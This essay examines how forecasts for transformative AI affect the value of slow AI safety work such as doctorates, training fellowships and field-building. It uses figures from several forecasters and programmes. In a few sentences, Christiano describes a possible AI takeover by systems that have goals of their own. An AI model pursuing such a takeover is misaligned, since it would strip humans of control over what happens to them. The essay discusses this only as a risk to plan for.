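# Medium-timeline assumptions in AI safety field-building, academic research and legislation

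## What AI safety projects assume about the arrival of transformative AI

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. It includes technical research, law and policy, and training people for both, and much of this work is slow. For example, a student who begins a five-year doctorate in the field in January 2027 will finish around the end of 2031. The graduate then joins an AI company, a university or a government institute in 2032, and perhaps within another year changes how a company trains or tests its models. Papers written during the doctorate may matter sooner, but if the main product of the degree is a trained researcher, the student is betting that the most consequential AI systems will not arrive before 2032 or 2033. The student can enrol without ever stating that assumption. A foundation that funds a new research institute makes the same kind of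 bet about a different year, as does a legislator whose bill would take effect in stages.

The year follows from the project's payoff lag, which is the time from starting a project to its first useful effect on how people build or govern AI. For the doctorate, the lag is five or six years. Judging the bet also requires a timeline, meaning a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a named milestone. People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which omits how widely the probability is spread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works through the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, held earlier in 2026 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was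 2030, and he put about 37% on dates after January 2033, when the student would already have spent a year in a job. His forecast therefore gave the degree a better than one in three chance of being useful in time, though someone who had heard only "2028" would have expected it to come too late. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.

The AI safety field can spread its portfolio, meaning all the money and labour that people spend on AI safety, across projects that assume different arrival dates for transformative AI. One student can hardly do the same. A doctorate that would be reckless as the field's only project may therefore be quite reasonable as one of several hundred.

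### Which milestone a date refers to

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. Ord's examples of the threshold are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), AI that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He sets the threshold there because work that comes to fruition afterwards will probably be severely disrupted. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older and looser term for AI with roughly human breadth. Ord would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher, though he grants that the point is now debatable. He thinks such vague terms work well enough for planning when the AI is still far off, but less well as it gets close.

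Most forecasters predict the date of something narrower than transformative AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. At the Automated Coder stage, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This is one way to define precisely what people mean by automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and development that produces better AI systems. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes later still and beats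 top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Forecasters who expect automated research to accelerate itself put those last two milestones close together, since the automated researchers would immediately start developing their successors. Wide economic effects could come more slowly. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs exists by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap". Companies first have to release the system, get past regulation and adapt it to particular uses. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster, with a 25% chance of a gap under three years and a 50% chance of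 one under ten. The same forecaster can therefore consistently predict the capability for the mid-2030s and its economic effect for the mid-2040s.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other things people may mean by timelines. One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This looks like the real deadline for much safety work, and it could pass before employment or growth figures change at all. A method for checking the output of automated researchers has to exist before companies hand their research over to them. A law to compensate displaced workers can come later, as long as it takes effect before AI displaces many of them, and on Alexander's numbers that displacement could easily come a decade after the handover.

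### Work that pays off late

Ord's essay for Forethought contains a list of actions that can do a great deal of good, but only after a number of years:

- founding a research field and nurturing it
- starting an organisation or company
- building a movement or community
- writing a book
- doing foundational research
- completing a PhD
- making a major career change
- climbing the ladder in a government or another large organisation
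- training promising students in AI safety or AI governance

Several of these are field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI safety, and founding the organisations that employ them.

Ord concedes that over a three-year horizon, quicker options beat most of the list. Much of the appeal of the slow options comes from compounding growth. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about a decade ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years, which includes planning it, getting a contract, writing it, waiting for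 the publisher, and then a year or more before it has much influence.

These examples are successes, chosen by someone who took part in some of them, so they are poor evidence about how well a typical new organisation or book will do. They are better evidence about how long large effects take to appear, since even these successes took five, ten or seventeen years.

### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

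Until recently, people could expect a lag of that size and still feel urgency. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short timelines" expected advanced AI in roughly 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing at once because that might take a long time. People with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all, and thought such work premature. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes this as a perfectly sensible dispute. The burden of proof was on people with short timelines. Toner cites, for example, a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

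Someone who in 2016 expected advanced AI between 2026 and 2036 could start a five-year doctorate, finish in 2021, and have five to fifteen years of useful work before it arrived. Forecasts then shortened sharply. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts it looked at had shortened its estimates, but judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

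A short timeline now means transformative AI within about three years, a medium timeline means about a decade, and a long timeline means two decades or more. The 2016 plan, though unchanged, has therefore gone from a short-timeline plan to one that needs at least a medium timeline. Career advice and funding strategies from before 2023 can mislead readers for the same reason, because their "short timelines" may include waits that people would now call medium or even long.

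### Forecasts in December 2026

Some of the earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. They published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any error undermines the main conclusions. If they are right, a student starting a doctorate at the time of the forecast would still be in the first year when AI takes over AI research.

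Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, told a lecture audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little hope as a private citizen fighting the US military. He insists that any number for this risk is subjective opinion. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he did estimate maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. AI could become able to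 take over and never try, so Christiano's probability of transformative AI within three years has to be at least as high as his probability of a takeover in that time.

Patel's own forecast shortened in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. *Timelines are getting crazy short*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), describes a similar shift, from years to possibly months. Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more reserved. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Mother Jones,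 reporting on the wave of alarm in November, noted that even most people who fear existential risks from AI think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Other forecasters give considerably later dates. Ord's distribution for transformative AI, from earlier in 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, which would leave the doctoral student about eight working years after graduation. But Erdil also gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, in which case the student would be less than halfway through the degree.

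The latest dates come from a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting, gave 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be around the late 2050s by rough arithmetic.

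The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that moved so many people in the autumn. Its experts also predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success, on a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. An error about the next 18 months does not imply a similar error about mid-century, but it is a reason to be less confident in the panel's later dates.

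Forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, but Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about what happens once AI does the research. In a "software-only singularity", developers' computing power is fixed and their data roughly fixed, but AI systems find more efficient ways to use both. The resulting better systems find still more, and years of progress happen in months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence supports perhaps a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The published evidence on whether the loop has started is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, whereas OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure.

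Patel is persuaded by the example of mathematics, where AI went in about three years from doing unreliable sums with four-digit numbers to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that AI research rewards the same persistence with well-defined problems and depends less on new theory than mathematics does. Mother Jones summarises the views of sceptics who accept that AI may surpass people in many domains but doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. They argue that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue, and that skill at AI research alone may not be enough to set off runaway progress.

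## How to discount a project for the chance that AI arrives first

People have to decide whether to start long projects before Erdil and Kokotajlo settle their disagreement, so any choice will rest on some assumption about when AGI will arrive. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Eli Lifland gives the example of law school, which has a high upfront cost and pays off over the rest of a career. If a prospective student thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the degree, it makes sense on the whole to enrol, because the student would regret it in that 10% of cases and be glad of it in the other 90%.

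Lifland was answering titotal, a physicist and blogger, who had objected that people should not base decisions on forecasting models with so little theory or data behind them. Lifland replied that people who decline to give a number still act on an assumption about when AGI will arrive. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative acts as if it were far away, while one who avoids all major commitments acts as if it might be very near. This seems right, but it shows only that the student needs a number, not that 10% is a good one, so it is worth doing the calculation with more than one forecast.

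### Payoff lag and in-time chance

The first step is to estimate the payoff lag, L, which usually ends some time after the work itself does.

The second step is to multiply the project's value by its in-time chance, which is the probability that transformative AI arrives after the payoff lag has passed. If T is the time until arrival, and V is what the project is worth when there is enough time for it, then

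discounted value = V × P(T > L)

Ord applies this to his own work in his essay for Forethought. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and after it came out he believed there was no time for another. He now thinks he overrated that argument. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years he allows for a book, so a new book has about an 80% chance of being in time and keeps that share of the value he would otherwise assign to it. If his best alternative would deliver its value immediately, the book needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable, before discounting, to remain the better choice. For any slow project, the required ratio is 1 divided by the chance that the project is in time.

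Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He argues that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. On his distribution, the discount for a ten-year project is less than a factor of two, so the discount alone would leave many such projects in first place. He presumably says only half because, as he also mentions, AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work with an immediate effect. The guess isn't based on data, and someone who expects AI sooner than Ord does should expect fewer slow projects to remain the best option.

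V is easy to misjudge because it is the project's value in worlds where AI arrives late, which may not look much like the present. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. By 2035, he suggests, other companies may lead the field, China may be ahead on chips, and double-digit unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. If AI arrives in 2035, a policy plan tailored to the current US administration could easily be finished in time but be worth very little by then. A research group that can move to new problems as they appear would lose less of its value.

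Many projects do some good before they are finished, and counting only the finished work is a common error. Suppose a doctorate begins in January 2027, and a quarter of its value comes from papers that change a company's practice by January 2029. The rest comes from the graduate's later work, which starts to have an effect in January 2033. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the chances of taking effect before AI arrives are 72% for the papers and 37% for the later work. Discounting the whole degree at the later date leaves 37% of its value, whereas discounting each part at its own date leaves 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 37%, or about 46%. Some projects have no early benefits to count. For example, a bill that has passed only one chamber of a legislature binds nobody, so its supporters should usually discount all of its value at the date it would take effect.

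### In-time chances from published forecasts

The table below shows the chance that a project pays off before AI arrives, based on four published forecasts. The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute account for the experts' 20% chance that the milestone does not come before 2100. The last column shows how many times as valuable a project must be, if it pays off in time, to match one that pays off at once.

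| Forecast | Milestone | Project pays off by | In-time chance | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Forethought, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 (3 years) | 90% | 1.1 |
| | | 2031 (5 years) | 80% | 1.25 |
| | | 2038 (12 years) | 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, as Ord splits it in Forethought | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 |
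| | | January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
| | | January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% | 1.5–2.9 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2039 | about 80% | 1.25 |
| | | 2050 | about 60% | 1.7 |
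| | | 2065 | about 40% | 2.5 |

The forecasters are not all predicting the same event, and mixing their milestones is another common error. For instance, AI could take over AI research years before the survey's milestone. The relevant event for a project is the one after which the project stops being useful. For a method of checking automated researchers, that event is the handover of research to them. Even the November forecast in the table is for a later milestone.

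Kokotajlo's dates are the starts of US presidential terms. Ord's split gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who assumed it would ignore the other 65%, making no preparations for arrival before 2029 and missing whatever becomes possible with more time. Zvi similarly says in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a plan is not good if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This test would be too strict for a single project, since it would rule out nearly everything with a lag of more than a year. It makes more sense for a portfolio, which can include quick projects in case AI arrives early and slow ones in case it arrives later.

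The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A planner who thinks a slowdown might happen should raise the in-time chance. Suppose the in-time chance for the end of 2027 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay AI's arrival past that date. The in-time chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%, or 60%.

These numbers can also change quickly. When Lifland and his co-authors corrected errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had found in the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland's estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. For a project that would finish at the end of 2027 and had to beat that milestone, the chance of finishing in time rose from about 45% to about 70%. Later, about two weeks after Ord published Kokotajlo's split, new evidence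 led the AI Futures Project to move its medians for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier.

A forecast needs adjusting as time passes, even without new evidence. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that AI would arrive within a year. If it doesn't, the remaining 90% has to be rescaled to 100%. Dividing by 0.9 raises his 72%, 37% and 24% to 80%, 41% and 27%.

Someone who would make the same decision under Ord's distribution and the November one needs no further analysis. Otherwise, the decision depends on which forecaster they believe, and learning more about the project will not settle it.

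### Projects that grow while they wait

Expressing the discount as a yearly rate is useful for projects whose value compounds, such as recruiting people who recruit others. Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years is a little over 4% a year. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the fall from 72% to 37% between January 2029 and January 2033 is about 15% a year. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a loss of roughly 30–60% over a year.

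Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which many AI safety workers and donors come, at 10–25% a year. Growth at that rate would easily offset Ord's discount. Offsetting Kokotajlo's would take growth of about 18%, which is within the range. Offsetting the November forecast would take at least 45%, and about 150% at its pessimistic end. A movement's past growth is only a loose guide to what one new programme will achieve, but the comparison explains how two people with different forecasts can agree about the merits of a recruiting scheme and disagree about whether to start it.

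*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an older and more formal version of this trade-off. It treats the arrival date as a probability distribution and calculates how fast donors should spend a fixed sum if the unspent money earns a return. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the money a year. With a median only a decade away, it is 5%. A discussion of the essay applies the same model to labour, assuming that the field has 1% of the labour it needs, that recruiting and training expand it by 20% a year, and that the median is again 2050. The best schedule then has everyone build capacity until 2050 and only afterwards moves some of them to research. This result depends heavily on the combination of fast growth and a distant median. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly, so it leaves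 out payoff lags.

### From a deadline to weights on periods

Multiplying a project's value by a single chance that it finishes in time assumes that all of its value arrives at once. That is tolerable for a book, but a degree yields a little value in every working year that follows it. The third step is therefore to weight separate periods instead of using a single date. Trevor Levin works through an example in *Timelines to what?*, an essay in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

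A person is choosing between a master's in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and going straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year from graduation through 2036, after which the advantage disappears. Levin assumes the student has no impact while studying.

Treating the median date for transformative AI as a deadline is probably the most common error. It gives full weight to every year before that date, although AI may well arrive sooner, and no weight to later years, although by definition there is an even chance that AI arrives after the median. Levin begins with an example of this error, in which the person takes a median of the end of 2033 as the deadline. Starting work now gives seven years before the deadline, and taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also seven, so the options tie.

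When Levin spreads AI's arrival date over four-year periods, the degree comes out slightly ahead, but that result depends on the distribution. The student gives up two years of ordinary work and gains 0.4 of a year's work in each of the eight years from 2029 to 2036. Weighting each year by the chance that AI has not yet arrived, and interpolating linearly between the published figures, gives a loss of about 1.9 years of work and a gain of about 2.3 on Ord's distribution, so the degree still comes out ahead. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the loss is about 1.6 years and the gain about 1.4, so the degree comes out behind.

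Levin's larger objection is to treating AI's arrival as the end of all useful work. He proposes weighting each period by its decision importance, which is the share of the decisions that matter for AI's outcome made in that period. Some of those decisions have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after somebody builds AI that could cause human extinction, and if humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use the AI it has built. Levin takes his figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives roughly a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by March 2031. In conversation, Greenblatt nevertheless endorsed weights that put 60% of decision importance after 2032.

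| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

If we count only decision importance, the student misses a period worth 15 and gains 40% on two periods worth a total of 45. That gain is 0.4 × 45 = 18, which is more than the 15 lost, so the degree is the better choice.

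Under these weights, a year is valuable if important decisions fall in it, even if AI can by then do a policy analyst's job better than any graduate. The gain of 18 exceeds the loss of 15 only if human policy work after 2028 keeps more than five-sixths of its usefulness. If it keeps half, the gain falls to 9 and the degree is a net loss. For a junior policy career, Ord's worry about plans that mature after transformative AI seems justified. The weights are also harder to check than a predicted date, because forecasters can eventually score a prediction about when AI automates research, but nobody will be able to observe what share of the important decisions fell between 2029 and 2032.

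### How leverage reverses the answer

Leverage is how much a given effort changes the outcome if AI arrives at a particular time. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can have more impact in. Levin thinks effort counts for more if the critical period comes early, mainly because fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be clearer which companies and governments to target. He multiplies the weight before 2029 by 3 and the weight after 2036 by one third. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights become roughly 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

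The student now gives up 44 and gains about 17 (40% of 43), so the degree is a large net loss. To break even, it would have to roughly double the student's impact in later years.

A multiplier far below 3 would give the same result. Before rescaling, the loss from the degree is 15 times the early multiplier and the gain is still 18, so the degree stops being worthwhile once the multiplier passes 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because Levin assumes that the degree has stopped helping by then. If it went on helping indefinitely, the threshold would be about 1.6. A student who kept up half of their policy work during the degree, through internships for example, would raise the threshold from 1.2 to 2.4, a bigger change than most arguments about AI timelines would produce.

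Levin says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving. He thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones.

In a rough research note on leverage, Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more when AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than when that happens by 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the later case therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. If Levin's multiplier of 3 measures risk reduction alone, this correction lowers it to between 2 and 2.3, still well above 1.2. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can work on the problem immediately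 could reduce the risk by enough in the earlier case to make up for this difference, while funders probably have more leverage if automation comes around 2035. Someone choosing between a master's and a first job in policy may not yet have that experience, so a multiplier for the field's experienced staff could be too high for this decision.

Levin regards a master's degree as a fairly flexible investment, so he does not rule it out for everyone. If the critical period has not come by 2029, the graduate can apply the training to whatever the situation then requires. Research aimed at a late arrival is less flexible, because researchers have to guess now what the development of transformative AI will look like many years ahead.

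## Field-building: how long recruits take to contribute

Running a reading group for students makes AI safer only through what the students go on to do. The delay before field-building has an effect is therefore mostly the time a recruit needs to get from a first meeting to useful work. The early part of that time is easy to estimate because training programmes publish their dates. Estimates of the later part, from the end of training to a job and then to supervising others, are mostly guesswork.

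### One recruit's path

A master's student in machine learning might first go to a university AI safety group in January 2027. Many people enter the field this way. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that 25% put a university group among their top four influences, a larger share than for any other programme or organisation the funder supported. The survey left out students who came to a few meetings and lost interest, so it cannot show how often people who attend a group go on to join the field.

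The student then takes an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety and governance, starts new ones every month. Each takes about 25–30 hours, so the student could easily finish by the end of February. Courses that include a project take longer. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) describes one that ran from June to October, in which half the participants completed their projects.

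The next step is ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills of AI safety research. In 2026, applications opened on 24 February, decisions went out on 15 April and the course ran from 25 May to 26 June. If the 2027 course follows the same calendar, our student would finish at the end of June 2027. Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, so the course saved them about a month of study, but it began three months after applications opened.

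The student also applies to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort closed on 7 June, and the 10-week fellowship ran from 28 September to 4 December, so fellows waited 16 weeks between the deadline and the start. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, which should shorten the wait for people who miss a deadline. Some fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

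By early December 2027 the student has had about 16 weeks of training over 11 months, assuming every application succeeds. ARENA had 571 applicants for a course that 26 people completed, and MATS had about 2,200 for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. One rejection can easily add four months.

Finding a job may be harder still. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count excludes the leading AI companies and jobs filled through organisations' networks. But the hiring managers BlueDot Impact interviewed for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also wanted people who could lead work independently from the start.

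MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations turn promising people away even when they can afford to hire them. Several interviewees also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. A recruit may therefore need an extension or a second fellowship. Of the more than 600 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset covering nine fellowships, 11% later did another.

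The table assumes a recruit takes four months to find a job and then works in it for two years before supervising anyone. Both figures are guesses, and the two-year figure could easily be too low.

| Stage | Time | Date for a recruit who starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 25–30 hours | February 2027 |
| Engineering course, including selection | 4 months | End of June 2027 |
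| Research fellowship, from application deadline to last day | 6 months | Early December 2027 |
| Optional extension | 6–12 months | June to December 2028 |
| First job | 4 months (assumed) | April 2028, or up to April 2029 after an extension |
| Supervising others | 2 years (assumed) | April 2030 to April 2031 |

The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives the student a 35–65% chance of finishing the fellowship before AI can beat top experts at virtually all tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 was later, with a 72% chance that this AI would not have arrived by January 2029, when the student would probably have a job. His median was 2030, about when the student would start to supervise others.

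Real careers vary a lot around this estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the people whose histories Bergal collected, received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He took a master's in machine learning and began a doctorate to prepare for safety work, started doing safety research on the side in 2022, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Max Nadeau was much quicker. At a retreat during college, he met a researcher who offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material, and the job led to an internship.

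Bergal chose people who now do high-impact work, so the collection contains no failures. Still, it helps to explain why estimates of the lag differ so much. Hobbhahn's eight years include all of his technical training, which is the slow part, whereas an experienced machine-learning engineer who attends the same first meeting has already done most of it. A commenter on the essay says that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. This is compatible with the table if "useful work" includes a paper written during a fellowship.

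### What the alumni figures measure

Programmes usually report how many of their alumni now work in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) says that BlueDot's courses had reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 (about 14%) had full-time AI safety roles. In early 2026, BlueDot's website said that 25% of graduates reported "impactful roles" within six months of a course. Both figures could be right, because some of the 7,000 had probably only just finished or had dropped out, and "impactful" may include jobs outside AI safety.

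Neither percentage measures how many people took their jobs because of the course. 80,000 Hours cautiously assumes that the course raised each of the 1,000 people's chances of joining the field by around 10%, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That would be an excellent result for an organisation that then had seven staff, but the 10% is illustrative and nobody has measured the actual effect.

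According to ARENA's latest report, six of the 26 participants in its summer 2026 course had full-time AI safety jobs at the end of the course that would start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA or in the shared office that hosts it. Crediting the course with all 12 outcomes would therefore greatly overstate its effect. The figures may also miss some of its effect, because ARENA surveyed participants on the last day, when few could have found work through the course. The previous cohort looked similar, with four participants in hiring processes at the end and 24 more applying or planning to apply.

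*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers a longer period. It reports a survey of people from the first four MATS programmes, which ran between late 2021 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. (Control is the attempt to keep AI systems safe even if they turn out to be misaligned.) Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who did not reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

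Later evidence makes the low end unlikely. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, puts the share of pre-2025 alumni who work on AI safety at 80%. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a figure of around 80% across nine fellowships, based on people's profiles rather than survey responses, though its compiler calls that figure directional. According to an analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey (123 respondents), those who answer are disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results are an upper bound on the programme's impact.

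Most people who complete a selective fellowship probably stay in the field for at least a year or two, but it is much less clear whether they would have entered it anyway. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and anyone who gets in has a good chance of finding another way into the field. For these recruits, the main benefit may be speed, which matters more if transformative AI arrives soon. Entering the field a year earlier lengthens a four-year career before transformative AI by 25%, but a twenty-year career by only 5%.

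### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most careful recent count, estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author counted 400 in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. The post's fitted curves, which go back to 2010, show slower annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

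The fitted rates are probably too low because the author estimated each organisation's present size from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, then assumed it had been that size since it was founded. This inflates the early numbers and flattens the curve. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, its founding year. The present total may also be too low. One commenter noticed that each revision of the dataset had added people who were already in the field in earlier years, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50–100% higher.

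BlueDot's alumni figures also support this, since nearly 1,000 people in full-time AI safety roles would be almost the whole field as the 2025 post counted it. The newest estimate comes from an October 2026 BlueDot Impact podcast with the organization's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, which says "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on making AI go well. This is an interview remark about a somewhat vaguer group. If it is right, some of the apparent growth since 2025 is real and some comes from counting more kinds of work.

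80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. A field of 2,500 people would add about 625 posts in a year if it grew by 25%, and only 1,000 even if it grew by 40%. Some fellows repeat a programme and some replace people who leave, but it is hard to see how most of this year's 2,000 could find research jobs soon.

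This lowers the value of recruiting one more junior researcher, whatever the date of transformative AI. The field is shorter of people who can run programmes or supervise researchers. When the policy institute IAPS advertised a fellowship, thousands of people applied, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it. Junior researchers without a supervisor have to wait for one, so adding someone who can supervise ten researchers helps more than adding an eleventh researcher.

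### Why compounding favours a late arrival

Forethought compares a world in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by the end of 2035. At the 10–25% yearly growth it cites for the effective altruism community, the eight extra years multiply people and money by about 2.1 to 6 (1.10^8 to 1.25^8). If automation comes at the end of 2027, the field has time for only one more year of growth and enters the critical period with between a sixth and a half of the people and money it would have had in 2035.

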